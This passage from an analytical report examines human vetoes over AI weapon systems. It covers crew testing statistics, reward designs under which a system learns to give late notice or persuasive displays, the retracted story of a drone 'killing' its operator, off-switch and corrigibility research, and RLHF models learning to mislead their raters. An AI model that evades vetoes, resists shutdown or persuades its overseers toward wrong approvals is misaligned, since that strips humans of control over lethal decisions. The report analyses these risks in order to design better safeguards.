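A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a crew catches the machine's errors. If a crew stops 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of its true rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 36 to 81 per cent. In the earlier comparison of defaults, a rate of 36 per cent would justify veto mode only if at least 85 per cent of the proposed targets were hostile, while a rate of 81 per cent would make veto mode better whatever the share of hostiles. Twenty planted errors are therefore too few to choose the default. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side of 60 per cent takes a little over 90 planted errors.

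Showing that a crew rarely misses an error also takes many trials. If the true miss rate is $q$, the chance of catching all of $n$ independent errors is $(1-q)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that $q$ is below 5 per cent, this chance must be no more than 0.05 when $q$ is 0.05:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05,\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

The test therefore needs 59 planted errors without a single miss. That is a harsh standard even for good crews, and a longer test that allows a few misses is fairer:

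| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed | Chance that a crew with a 2% miss rate passes | Chance that a crew with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |

The evaluators must choose the row before the test. If they start with 59 errors, see one miss and then extend the test to 93, a poor crew gets a second chance to pass and the confidence falls below 95 per cent.

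These numbers also assume that the results are independent, which is unlikely when the same people face error after error. If five crews each face 12 errors and results within a crew have a correlation of 0.1, the 60 errors provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. Testing more crews therefore improves the estimate more than giving each crew more errors.

A good overall result can hide a weakness in catching one type of error. A crew that catches ten out of ten errors of one type in testing could still miss up to 26 per cent of errors of that type. Evaluators should concentrate on the types that would do most harm and avoid padding the total with errors that are easy to catch.

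### Crews who know they are being tested

People who expect planted errors will look for them. If a crew on a real watch sees one wrong proposal a month and the test contains one every ten minutes, the test removes the rarity that makes real errors hard to catch. But making errors rarer lengthens the test. At one error per four-hour watch, a test with 59 errors takes 236 hours of simulation.

A reasonable compromise is to spread the errors over months of routine training. Crews would agree in advance that some sessions will contain errors, without knowing which sessions, and many would contain none. Some errors should come in the last hour of a watch or just after a handover. The people running the session shouldn't know the schedule either, since an instructor who leans forward when an error is due can alert the crew.

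Evaluators can measure the effect of expecting errors by warning crews about them in some sessions and not in others. If crews stop 90 per cent of the errors when warned and 60 per cent when not, the calculations should use the lower figure. The sessions with warnings show what crews can do with full attention, so a poor result there suggests a problem with the evidence or the time available rather than complacency.

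The test also has to be repeated after a major software update. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports an experiment in which an aid's reliability changed while people used it. Their trust did not adjust to the change, even though they got immediate feedback on their performance. A crew that learned to trust one version may treat the next one the same way.

### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

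The best-supported remedy is to have operators check the machine's answer against separate evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that the most effective designs promote critical engagement and independent verification. The responsibility model supports the same advice in theory, since an operator without separate evidence has nothing to add to the machine's answer. Operators could, for example, identify a track before the machine's label appears. This suits slow aircraft better than missiles because operators have more time to identify them.

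Correcting the machine must also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. A console would discourage the veto in the same way if operators could accept a shot with one press but had to enter a track number and a reason before stopping it. They can give the reason after the engagement.

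Forced checks, such as having the operator enter whether a track is climbing before the system may fire, make it harder to approve without looking. They conflict with veto mode, because a system that holds fire until the operator finishes the check is really in consent mode, and if it fires anyway, the check isn't forced. A designer could require checks only for tracks with weak or conflicting evidence and accept that those tracks will need consent.

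Reminders to stay alert are a weaker kind of forced check. After American regulators found that Tesla's Autopilot did not keep drivers engaged, the company recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add alerts and checks. Kahn and colleagues note that the regulators opened a new investigation four months later and that it is not yet clear how well the changes work.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which complacency was more likely when an aid gave no explanation for its behaviour. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Putting the weakest evidence first, as suggested for Patriot's display, would at least show the operator where to check.

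Training operators on false alarms and wrong labels could plausibly help, but there is less direct evidence for it. People catch more failures when they encounter them more often, which suggests that practice with planted errors would help. Hawley's demonstration course for Patriot crews had good results with difficult cases, and the West Point cadets did better than the public, but neither result isolates the effect of seeing a machine fail. After a month with a machine that is wrong one time in five, a crew may start to veto real engagements, so the training should include the true error rate and count false vetoes as mistakes.

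The reason for rotating operators is the finding that attention fades during long watches. This finding supports limiting the time one person spends watching for rare errors, but it doesn't establish whether the limit should be 30 minutes or two hours. Each change of operator also requires a handover, where information can be lost. On the Gettysburg, the new watch did not know that IFF was faulty. A designer can compare schedules by planting the same errors in each, some late in long watches and others in the first few minutes after a change of operator.

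## Setting the system's objective so that it does not work against the veto

A crew can stop a wrong engagement only if it learns about it in time. How early it learns depends partly on the system's objective, which is the quantity that designers build or train the system to maximise.

According to public descriptions, Aegis and Patriot follow written rules. They don't try to maximize a score, and a veto doesn't change what they propose later. For such systems, "objective" means the thresholds and priorities that designers set, such as how closely a track must match a description before the system proposes to engage it. In 2003, Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles in effect gave priority to avoiding missed missiles over avoiding mislabelled aircraft, whether or not anyone intended this. Engineers who disagree with such a priority can find the threshold and change it.

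In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function that scores the results of the software's actions, and training repeatedly adjusts the software towards behaviour that scores higher. Designers don't have to specify when the system should alert the operator. If late alerts score higher, training will tend to produce them.

The evidence on how this kind of training interacts with a human veto is theory and simulation. None of it comes from fielded weapons.

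### How a score can favour late notice

Suppose a system proposes 100 engagements, 90 against hostile targets and ten against friendly forces, and training determines how long before launch it alerts the operator. All the figures are invented, and we assume that every shot fired hits.

| | 30 seconds' notice | 5 seconds' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Friends the operator saves | 8 | 2 |
| Hostiles the operator wrongly spares | 12 | 3 |
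| Friends hit | 2 | 8 |
| Hostiles hit | 78 | 87 |
| **Score**: 1 point per completed engagement | 80 | 95 |
| **Score**: 1 point per hostile hit, minus 10 per friend hit | 58 | 7 |
| **Score**: the same, but only one in ten friends hit is recorded | 76 | 79 |

If the designers reward completed engagements, late notice scores 95 and early notice scores 80, because the system loses a point for every veto, including those that save a friend. Subtracting 10 points for each friend hit puts early notice ahead, but the penalty applies only when somebody discovers the mistake. If a share $r$ of the friends hit is recorded, early notice scores $78-20r$ and late notice scores $87-80r$, so late notice still scores higher when $r$ is below 15 per cent.

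A share that low is quite possible. The easiest record to keep is the system's own label for each target, which lists every friend it hit as hostile. Somebody has to find out independently what the target was, which is hard when the wreckage is at sea or behind enemy lines.

A larger penalty would compensate for poor records if the designers knew what share of friends was recorded. With one friend in ten recorded, a penalty of 100 points restores the average scores of 58 and 7. But if every friend is recorded, the same penalty gives early notice a score of minus 122, and the system would score higher by proposing nothing, which scores zero.

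A change that looks like an improvement can also give the operator late notice. Suppose the software alerts the operator when its confidence in a hostile label passes 80 per cent. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent reduces false alarms, but it also delays the alert because the software needs more radar data to reach the higher threshold. Managers of a rule-based system could make the same mistake by hand if they compared software versions only by how many engagements each completed.

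### The drone that "killed" its operator

A well-known story illustrates the worry, though its events never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that was being trained to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. Hamilton said that because the drone earned points for destroying sites, it killed the operator, who was refusing some of the strikes. When trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

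Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke", according to The War Zone's 2023 report on the speech. The simulation was a hypothetical case from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run it. An Air Force spokesperson denied that any such simulation took place. The story is therefore not evidence of what a trained drone would do, though Hamilton still called the outcome plausible.

How plausible it is depends on the default. Suppose the drone finds 100 sites and the operator refuses 20 of them:

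| If the operator is silent, the drone | Sites destroyed with the operator and link working | Sites destroyed without them |
|---|---|---|
| Holds fire | 80 | 0 |
| Fires | 80 | 100 |

If a drone needs human approval for every strike, it earns no points when nobody can give that approval. It gains from the operator's death or a broken link only if it is allowed to fire when it gets no answer, or if it can somehow attack without permission. The designers' choice of what the drone does when the link is lost therefore also determines whether training could reward it for losing the link.

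The War Zone asked why the drone would merely lose points for attacking its own side when its designers could have blocked such attacks outright. The question is worth asking about any penalty, because a penalty discourages only the acts that somebody thought to list, and in the story nobody had listed the tower. Even a listed act can raise the drone's total score if the reward for the mission is larger than the penalty.

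### Why uncertainty can make a veto worth having

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that maximises its expected score would leave its off switch working. In the model, a robot has one possible action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's score is $U$, the value of the action to the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

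Acting at once is worth the average of $U$, and switching off is worth zero. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational human allows the action only when $U$ is positive. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0),$$

which is never negative. It is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's stop is useful to the robot because it prevents an action that would have lowered its own score.

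The result depends on how accurately the operator vetoes. The values below show what each option is worth for a single track, scoring 1 point for firing on a hostile and minus 10 for firing on a friend. The imperfect operator has 30 seconds' notice and stops 80 per cent of shots at friends and about 13 per cent of shots at hostiles.

| Machine's estimate that the track is hostile | Fire without asking | Hold fire without asking | Ask a perfect operator | Ask the imperfect operator |
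|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | -3.40 | 0 | 0.60 | -0.28 |
| 90% | -0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Asking a perfect operator is always best, but asking the imperfect one is best only when the machine's estimate is between about 70 and 98 per cent. Below that range the machine scores more by holding fire, and above it by firing without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

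Five seconds' notice makes even a capable air-defence operator's decisions much less useful. When the machine's estimate is 90 per cent, asking the operator is worth 0.07 instead of 0.58. The table also uses the machine's own estimate, which may be wrong. If that estimate is 99 per cent but the machine is right only 90 per cent of the time, firing without asking would score higher, even though asking is far better. A designer who relies on the machine's uncertainty therefore has to test whether the software's stated confidence matches its error rate, especially in unfamiliar traffic.

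Later work has generalised the model without removing this condition. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved it for any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when the human is imperfect, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however, as the 99 per cent row shows. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues more generally that a veto is a disadvantage to a machine that treats its goal as settled but can be useful to one that is uncertain about it.

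The original model also assumes that nothing is lost by asking, but in missile defence asking takes time. When the system is 99 per cent confident that a track is hostile, if the delay would let more than about one hostile in ten through, firing without asking is better than asking even a perfect operator. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an online essay, examines this assumption and two others, that the human is rational and that the game lasts one round. Over several rounds, a machine that lets itself be switched off gives up whatever it could have gained or learned later. Stopping a single engagement is closer to the original game than switching off the whole weapon, because the system can still engage the next track.

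### What the operator knows that the machine doesn't

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. They proved that if the human's information adds nothing to the machine's, the machine can get the best possible score without ever asking the human. If the machine's information adds nothing to the human's, it can get that score by always asking. The first case applies to an operator whose only evidence is the software's own track. Giving that operator a separate source of evidence also gives a machine designed this way a reason to wait for the operator's answer.

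When the human and the machine each know something the other doesn't, the machine may do best by asking the human only sometimes. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. It knows whether the code was written for an old or a new operating system, but only the human knows which system the computer runs. Code for the old system does little harm on the new one, while code for the new system could crash an old computer. The pair averages 1 point if the assistant always asks, and 1.75 if it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code.

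This is sensible for deleting files and for pointing a radar. For launching a missile, it means that even a machine with the right goal might fire without asking the operator when it predicts that a mistake would do little harm. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information, or the machine less, made the machine ask less often. These cases are a reason not to rely on the machine's own estimate of whether asking is worthwhile to keep the veto working. They don't justify a poorer display, because better information never lowered the best score the human and machine could reach together.

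### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Another approach is to keep the machine from learning that vetoes reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box in a warehouse and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human switches the robot off and carries it indoors. Working outside therefore earns about 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners still want it to fetch boxes. A weapon that loses points when its early alerts lead to vetoes could similarly learn to give alerts late.

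They call a learning system safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to behave as it should if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Some common methods already do this. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

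Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. The important term is the maximum, which uses the best action available next, even if a human prevented the system from taking it. An early alert therefore gets credit for the shot that would have followed, and the veto doesn't count against it. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, so it learns to avoid interruptions, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change corrects this.

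Two assumptions in the proof for Q-learning make the result hard to apply to a weapon. The first is that the system repeatedly tries every action in every situation. To allow this, the system has to ignore some stop orders early in training, with a probability that shrinks towards zero, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with live missiles. The second is that the reward is already correct. If it isn't, a safely interruptible system will not learn to avoid vetoes by giving late notice, but it won't learn from them either, and may keep proposing to hit the same friendly aircraft after each veto.

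Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for high-scoring behaviour could have the same property. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the answer depends on what the learning method optimises. Methods that maximise the total reward actually received adapt to human overrides, while Q-learning ignores them. But in small simulations, systems trained with methods that ignored overrides also walked into a hazard that made their later movements partly random. A designer can therefore learn little about how vetoes will affect a system from a contractor's assurance that it "uses reinforcement learning". The designer needs to know which method was used and to see how the trained system behaves with and without vetoes.

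### Paying the system for being stopped

Designers can also remove the system's incentive to avoid a veto by compensating it. When somebody stops the system, it receives a reward equal to what it could have expected from carrying on. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person ready to destroy a misbehaving AI with a detonator. The AI would have reason to seize the detonator unless its designers made it indifferent to the explosion. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) developed the idea as one route to a "corrigible" system, one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down.

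In the notice-time example, suppose the system gets the same score for a vetoed shot as it would have got for firing. If it gets a point for every completed engagement, it scores 100 whether it gives 30 seconds' notice or five, so the bad reward no longer favours late notice. But compensation also cancels the effect of a good reward. If the system loses 10 points for each friend hit, it now scores minus 10 with either notice time, because it also loses points for the friends that the operator saved. Compensation has removed the 51-point advantage that early notice had under this reward.

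A system that scores the same whether or not the operator vetoes its action has no incentive to prevent a veto, but also none to help the operator notice that one is needed. Any small side benefit can then decide how it behaves. If an early alert uses a little more computing time or delays the next task by a second, training will favour a late one.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formalizes this problem with a case in which a machine obeys every shutdown order but gains slightly from influencing the human, who may then fail to give the order when it is needed. Under two versions of indifference, the machine chooses to influence the human, who ends up worse off on average than if the machine had been off all along. Under the simpler version, the machine also plans as though no stop order will come, so it has no reason to maintain a radio that it needs only for receiving one. Under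 a later version, the machine prepares for the order but still doesn't make sure that the human is properly informed.

They propose three requirements instead. The system must shut down when told to. The human must be "vigilant", which means asking for a shutdown whenever the available information makes it the better choice. Stopping must itself be safe. Together, these requirements guarantee that using the system is, on average, no worse than a neutral outcome.

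A vigilant operator is useful only with good information. In the example, an operator who knows only that one proposed target in ten is a friend should veto every shot, since the average shot is worth minus 0.1. The requirement that stopping be safe is even harder to meet. A loitering munition can often break off without harm, but a missile defence that stops during an attack may let people die, so the guarantee doesn't cover the situation where armed forces most want veto mode.

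More recent work still does not ensure that the system informs the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to alter any goal so that the system accepts updates to it. This method is more general than the off-switch game, which requires the machine to already be trying to serve the human. But whether the system keeps the human informed still depends on the original goal, so somebody has to reward a weapon for giving early and accurate notice, or require it to do so.

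Requiring a system to be strictly neutral about being stopped can work against the veto. Thornley's earlier definition of the shutdown problem required that a machine try neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because it may be good for a machine to encourage one when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. It may likewise be good for a weapon system to encourage the veto of a single shot. A display that puts the weakest evidence first will cause more vetoes, and designers should not penalise it for that.

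### Fixing notice outside the learned part

Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by setting the notice time themselves instead of leaving it to training. A small separate program could record when each proposal appeared on the operator's screen and block the launch until 30 seconds had passed. A bad reward could still produce bad proposals, but it couldn't shorten the veto window. Compared with late notice, the rule in the example saves six friends per 100 proposals but lets nine more hostiles through.

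Ryan Carey made a similar case in a reply to the off-switch game. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, summarises his argument in *New paper: "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework"*. He argues that shutdown should work as long as one small verified module is correct, and should not depend on all of the machine's beliefs and rewards. This is the most convincing remedy for notice times, because engineers can test a clock and a launch block far more thoroughly than a trained network.

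A learned system could satisfy the 30-second notice rule by proposing every track as early as possible. If it proposed 300 engagements instead of 100, the operator would have the same notice but a third of the attention for each. The separate program should therefore also limit how many proposals can be open at once. Some targets are too fast to allow 30 seconds' notice. Any exception for them should depend on measured range and speed, because if it depended on a learned label, the learned system would control when the rule applied.

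### Hard limits and strict priorities

The launch block is a hard constraint, a limit that the system can't trade against reward. Robotics researchers call this general kind of device a safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a separate process that checks each action and replaces only those that would take the system out of a set of safe situations. The learning software gets no information about the filter, so it learns as if the filter's effects were part of its environment.

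A weapon's filter could enforce a boundary on the map, a minimum notice time or an order to hold fire, because a computer can check all of these. It can't enforce "never hit a friend", because applying that rule requires identifying the target correctly. Carey and Everitt's algorithm, which maximises reward subject to their three requirements, has the same problem. To check whether the operator is vigilant, it would need a specification of what the operator values, and a designer who could write one would have much less need of a veto.

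*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that software trained behind a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. This matters in wartime because a commander under heavy attack may want to switch off the 30-second rule, and the software behind it may never have learned to give notice by itself. The designers should either make the filter impossible to remove or test the software without it before anyone has the authority to switch it off.

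A human can act as the filter during training. In *Trial without Error* (2017), software learned to play three Atari games while a person watched every frame for the first four and a half hours and blocked disastrous moves. A second program then learned to imitate the person and took over. Comparison software trained without blocking never stopped making disastrous moves. But some other games would have needed years of human time, and a simulated air battle contains many more situations than an Atari game like Pong.

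Designers can also rank goals instead of adding them up. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a system five objectives in strict order: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing its task. No number of extra hits could then make up for disabling the stop button. If the goals were added up, a system that earned one point per hit would come out ahead by accepting a 10-point penalty to hit 11 more hostiles. The paper's guarantees still depend on a reasonably vigilant human. A designer would also have to require timely notice in one of the higher-ranked objectives, because a truthful alert can still arrive five seconds before launch.

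### Scoring vetoes and checking outcomes

Even if the operator always gets the same notice, designers need to decide how a veto affects the score, because the reward still shapes what the system proposes. If a completed engagement earns a point and a vetoed one earns zero, the system has an incentive to avoid vetoes. Compensating it for the lost point removes that incentive, but also leaves the benefit of a good veto out of the score.

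Leaving vetoed engagements out of the training data can make the software underestimate its error rate. In the example with 30 seconds' notice, friends make up ten of the 100 proposals but only two of the 80 that go ahead. Software that learned only from those 80 would estimate its error rate at 2.5 per cent instead of 10. Orseau and Armstrong also caution that removing interrupted episodes is likely to introduce a bias.

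A better rule is to score each proposal by what the target turned out to be, and to score the alert separately by whether it came on time with the evidence the operator needed. A veto by itself would then earn or cost nothing. Proposing to hit a friend would count as a mistake even if the operator prevented it, and a false veto wouldn't count against a correct proposal. (Treating the operator's decision as the truth about the target creates other problems, which belong to the design of approval.)

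This depends on knowing what the targets were. In a simulator every target's identity is known, so $r$ is 100 per cent, which is a strong reason to train the software there and freeze it before deployment. But the simulated operator has to be realistic. If it answers correctly in a tenth of a second, it will make as many good vetoes with five seconds' notice as with 30, and training won't teach the system to give the longer notice.

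After deployment, independent auditors could investigate a random sample of engagements, using flight records, wreckage and reports of missing aircraft. If they investigate one in five and identify every target correctly, counting each friendly aircraft they find five times gives the right penalty on average. But the estimated penalty would be very uncertain for a system that fires rarely. Patriot made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, so a one-in-five sample would have covered about two and would most likely have missed both engagements of friendly aircraft. When there are so few engagements, the auditors should investigate all of them.

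Auditing notice times is relatively easy, because the system's clock already provides the data. The developers can compare software versions by how many seconds of notice the operator got for each type of target. If a new version completes more engagements but its median notice falls from 30 seconds to 20, they should find out how many of the extra engagements an operator would have stopped with 30 seconds of notice.

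## Keeping approval from becoming the goal

Finding out what a target really was can take months, whereas an operator's approval arrives within seconds and is easy to record, so designers may be tempted to score proposals by whether they were approved. But a system can win more approvals either by proposing better targets or by making bad ones look better, and a count of approvals doesn't distinguish between the two. Approval-seeking is behaviour that makes approval more likely without improving the proposal.

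The problem mainly concerns decision aids, programs that propose targets for a person to accept or reject, often in strikes planned hours or days ahead. These work in consent mode, but in veto mode silence counts as approval, so a system could gain approvals by notifying the person late.

### A display that wins more approvals

Suppose a decision aid proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and its designers try two displays. All the figures are invented.

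| | Plain display | Persuasive display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected, out of 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Right targets rejected, out of 90 | 8 | 3 |
| Targets approved | 85 | 95 |
| Wrong targets approved | 3 | 8 |

Training that rewards approvals will favor the persuasive display, even though operators then approve 8 wrong targets instead of 3. This can happen without anyone intending it. The software might leave out a blurred photograph, print its confidence in larger type or write a smoother summary, and training would keep whichever changes led to more approvals.

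With the second display, operators also approve five more right targets, but that is a good exchange only if hitting a wrong target is less bad than missing a right one. The display has made operators worse at recognising a wrong target, since the share of their refusals that were justified falls from 7 in 15 to 2 in 5. If they had only become less cautious, they would have kept the refusals they were surest of, and the share would have risen.

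A more persuasive display may raise the approval rate more than better targeting would. If engineers improved the software until all 100 targets were right, operators with the plain display would still approve only about 91. With the persuasive display, operators approve 95 even when ten of the 100 targets are wrong.

### When people's ratings train a language model

The best evidence that approval can become the goal comes from language models. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the developers train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

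*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants trained with human feedback all showed sycophancy, matching a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. People were more likely to prefer an answer that agreed with them, and they sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

Convincing errors are harder to recognise than flattery. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check work that a model produced before and after this kind of training. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, with the model arguing for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it.

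| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more correct. After the first kind of training, the readers misjudged 58.5 per cent of answers, worse than tossing a coin. The readers used the full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

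The trained model learned to argue more consistently and to invent more believable evidence. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. After training, its programs were harder to read but still passed the few tests the students wrote. Wen and colleagues had found that people mostly checked programs with simple tests, so they imitated human approval by basing the programming reward on the two easiest tests.

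Rewarding correctness itself improved the model's work, and when the model was wrong, it misled people far less often. A method that examines a model's internal activity had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained on approvals. Developers who train on approvals therefore can't assume they will be able to detect the damage afterwards.

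These were small models, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that human ratings always reward flattery. It counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correcting or qualifying. In three large collections of human ratings, raters more often preferred the more agreeable answer, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of that preference was for agreement with valid claims.

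The results also depended on who rated the answers. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Raters in a project designed to collect diverse values from five countries leaned slightly against it. This difference weakens the simple claim that raters reward flattery, but it does not undermine the findings of Wen and colleagues, because agreeing with a user is a different fault from convincing the user of something false.

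Replacing the human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on an AI judge's scores. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge's criteria emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony than when they played those values down.

### How much of this applies to targeting aids

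No public study appears to have tested whether a targeting aid trained on approvals learns to persuade its operators. The language-model experiments show it could happen, but their percentages can't be used to estimate how often.

The more the software controls what the operator reads, the more room it has to persuade. An aid that fills in a fixed form with an image, a date and a location has little influence beyond choosing which targets to propose, while one that writes its own summary has much more. The American Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and recommends targets. It also drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, an article by the British campaign group Drone Wars that cites Military Times. If every proposal comes with a fluent justification,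 weak proposals could be harder to recognise. There is no public evidence that anyone trained Maven to win approvals.

Military reviewers may resist persuasion better than the people in these experiments, as the West Point cadets did in the aircraft-identification test. But they may have less time and no complete passage to check the argument against.

As with late notice, managers can produce the same result without machine learning, in this case by comparing two displays and keeping the one that gets more approvals. A contract that pays for a high "acceptance rate" would encourage the developer to do this repeatedly.

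The software also influences the decision before the operator sees anything. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that a final approval comes too late because algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked targets. They would build the commander's intentions and limits into the software from the start. The article reports no trial of the idea. As with the firing rules on Aegis ships, an operator would still have to catch proposals that satisfy every limit but are wrong.

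### Staff judged by output

People can also come to treat approval as the goal. The best-known allegations of this concern Israel's war in Gaza. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) summarises investigations that the magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024, based on anonymous sources. One source said automation had raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day. Another complained that the work was like a factory and that staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

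The 2024 investigation described Lavender, a system that reportedly marked people as suspected militants. A source said that reviewers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. According to the reporting, Lavender made errors in roughly 10 per cent of cases, including marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none. Checking a target's sex could not show whether a man had been wrongly marked.

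The Israeli army denied this account in 2024. It said that it did not use AI to identify people as militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Analysts may have had these rules and still taken the alleged shortcuts. But the two accounts of what the software did contradict each other, and outsiders can't tell which is right from anonymous testimony and an official statement.

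Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced shortages of time. A nuclear missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, so leaders deciding how to respond face an inherent shortage. Software that recognises a launch sooner may not help them, because somebody then has to check whether the warning is correct. If the software saves four minutes and the check takes five, the leaders have a minute less to decide.

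In Gaza, they argue, commanders created the shortage of time by expecting people to keep up with the machine. The reported numbers make this plausible. One reviewer working an eight-hour shift could spend nearly five minutes on each of 100 targets, 14 times as long as the reported 20 seconds. That calculation combines figures from different investigations, and some targets may have been about to move. Still, designers should ask whether a deadline exists because the target may move or because of the schedule for producing targets.

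The American campaign against Iran raised similar concerns in 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says armed forces mainly use such systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was a girls' school in Minab, where the attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation when O'Connor wrote in late November.

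According to Drone Wars, a Bloomberg investigation found that staff had reassessed and approved more than a thousand potential targets in days, when similar work had previously taken weeks or months. Some staff expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, so they may have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that the intelligence was sound, much as the Gettysburg's crew treated missing IFF replies as informative. The school had once been part of a military site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years.

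### Britain's plans for 2026

Britain is building a "digital targeting web" to make targeting faster. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a set of connected systems that will link sensors to decision-makers and then to weapons. The government has announced £1 billion for it, with the first parts due in 2026 and delivery in 2027, although delays to other defence programmes may hold it up. In its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Defence says it wants to "act faster than our adversaries".

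According to Drone Wars, retired General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write Britain's defence review, told a parliamentary committee that the digital targeting web would rank targets and assign them to weapons under human supervision. POST notes that Britain has a policy of "meaningful human control" over such systems and does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons.

Speed and human control are compatible if the web moves data faster and leaves the time saved for judgement. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a ship detects drones approaching a base, and the warning goes automatically to staff at a headquarters, who confirm the threat and order a jet to attack. If the warning arrives 40 seconds sooner, the staff could spend that time checking it or send the jet earlier. A target for total response time would encourage them to send the jet earlier. UK Defence Journal describes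 a report on British targeting that warns against aiming for a set number of targets in a set time, because this risks removing human judgement.

### What the remedies cost in time

Several remedies exist, and most of the work they require falls outside the moment of decision. The table gives invented but plausible figures for the time they add per 100 proposals with the plain display, assuming that an objection takes 30 seconds to read and a second look takes five minutes.

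| Remedy | Added before the decision | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Score proposals by what the targets were | None | Days to months per investigation |
| Show evidence against each target | 50 minutes | None |
| Hide who approves what from the learning software | Almost none | Almost none |
| Investigate an unusually high approval rate | None | 100 minutes to recheck 20 approvals |
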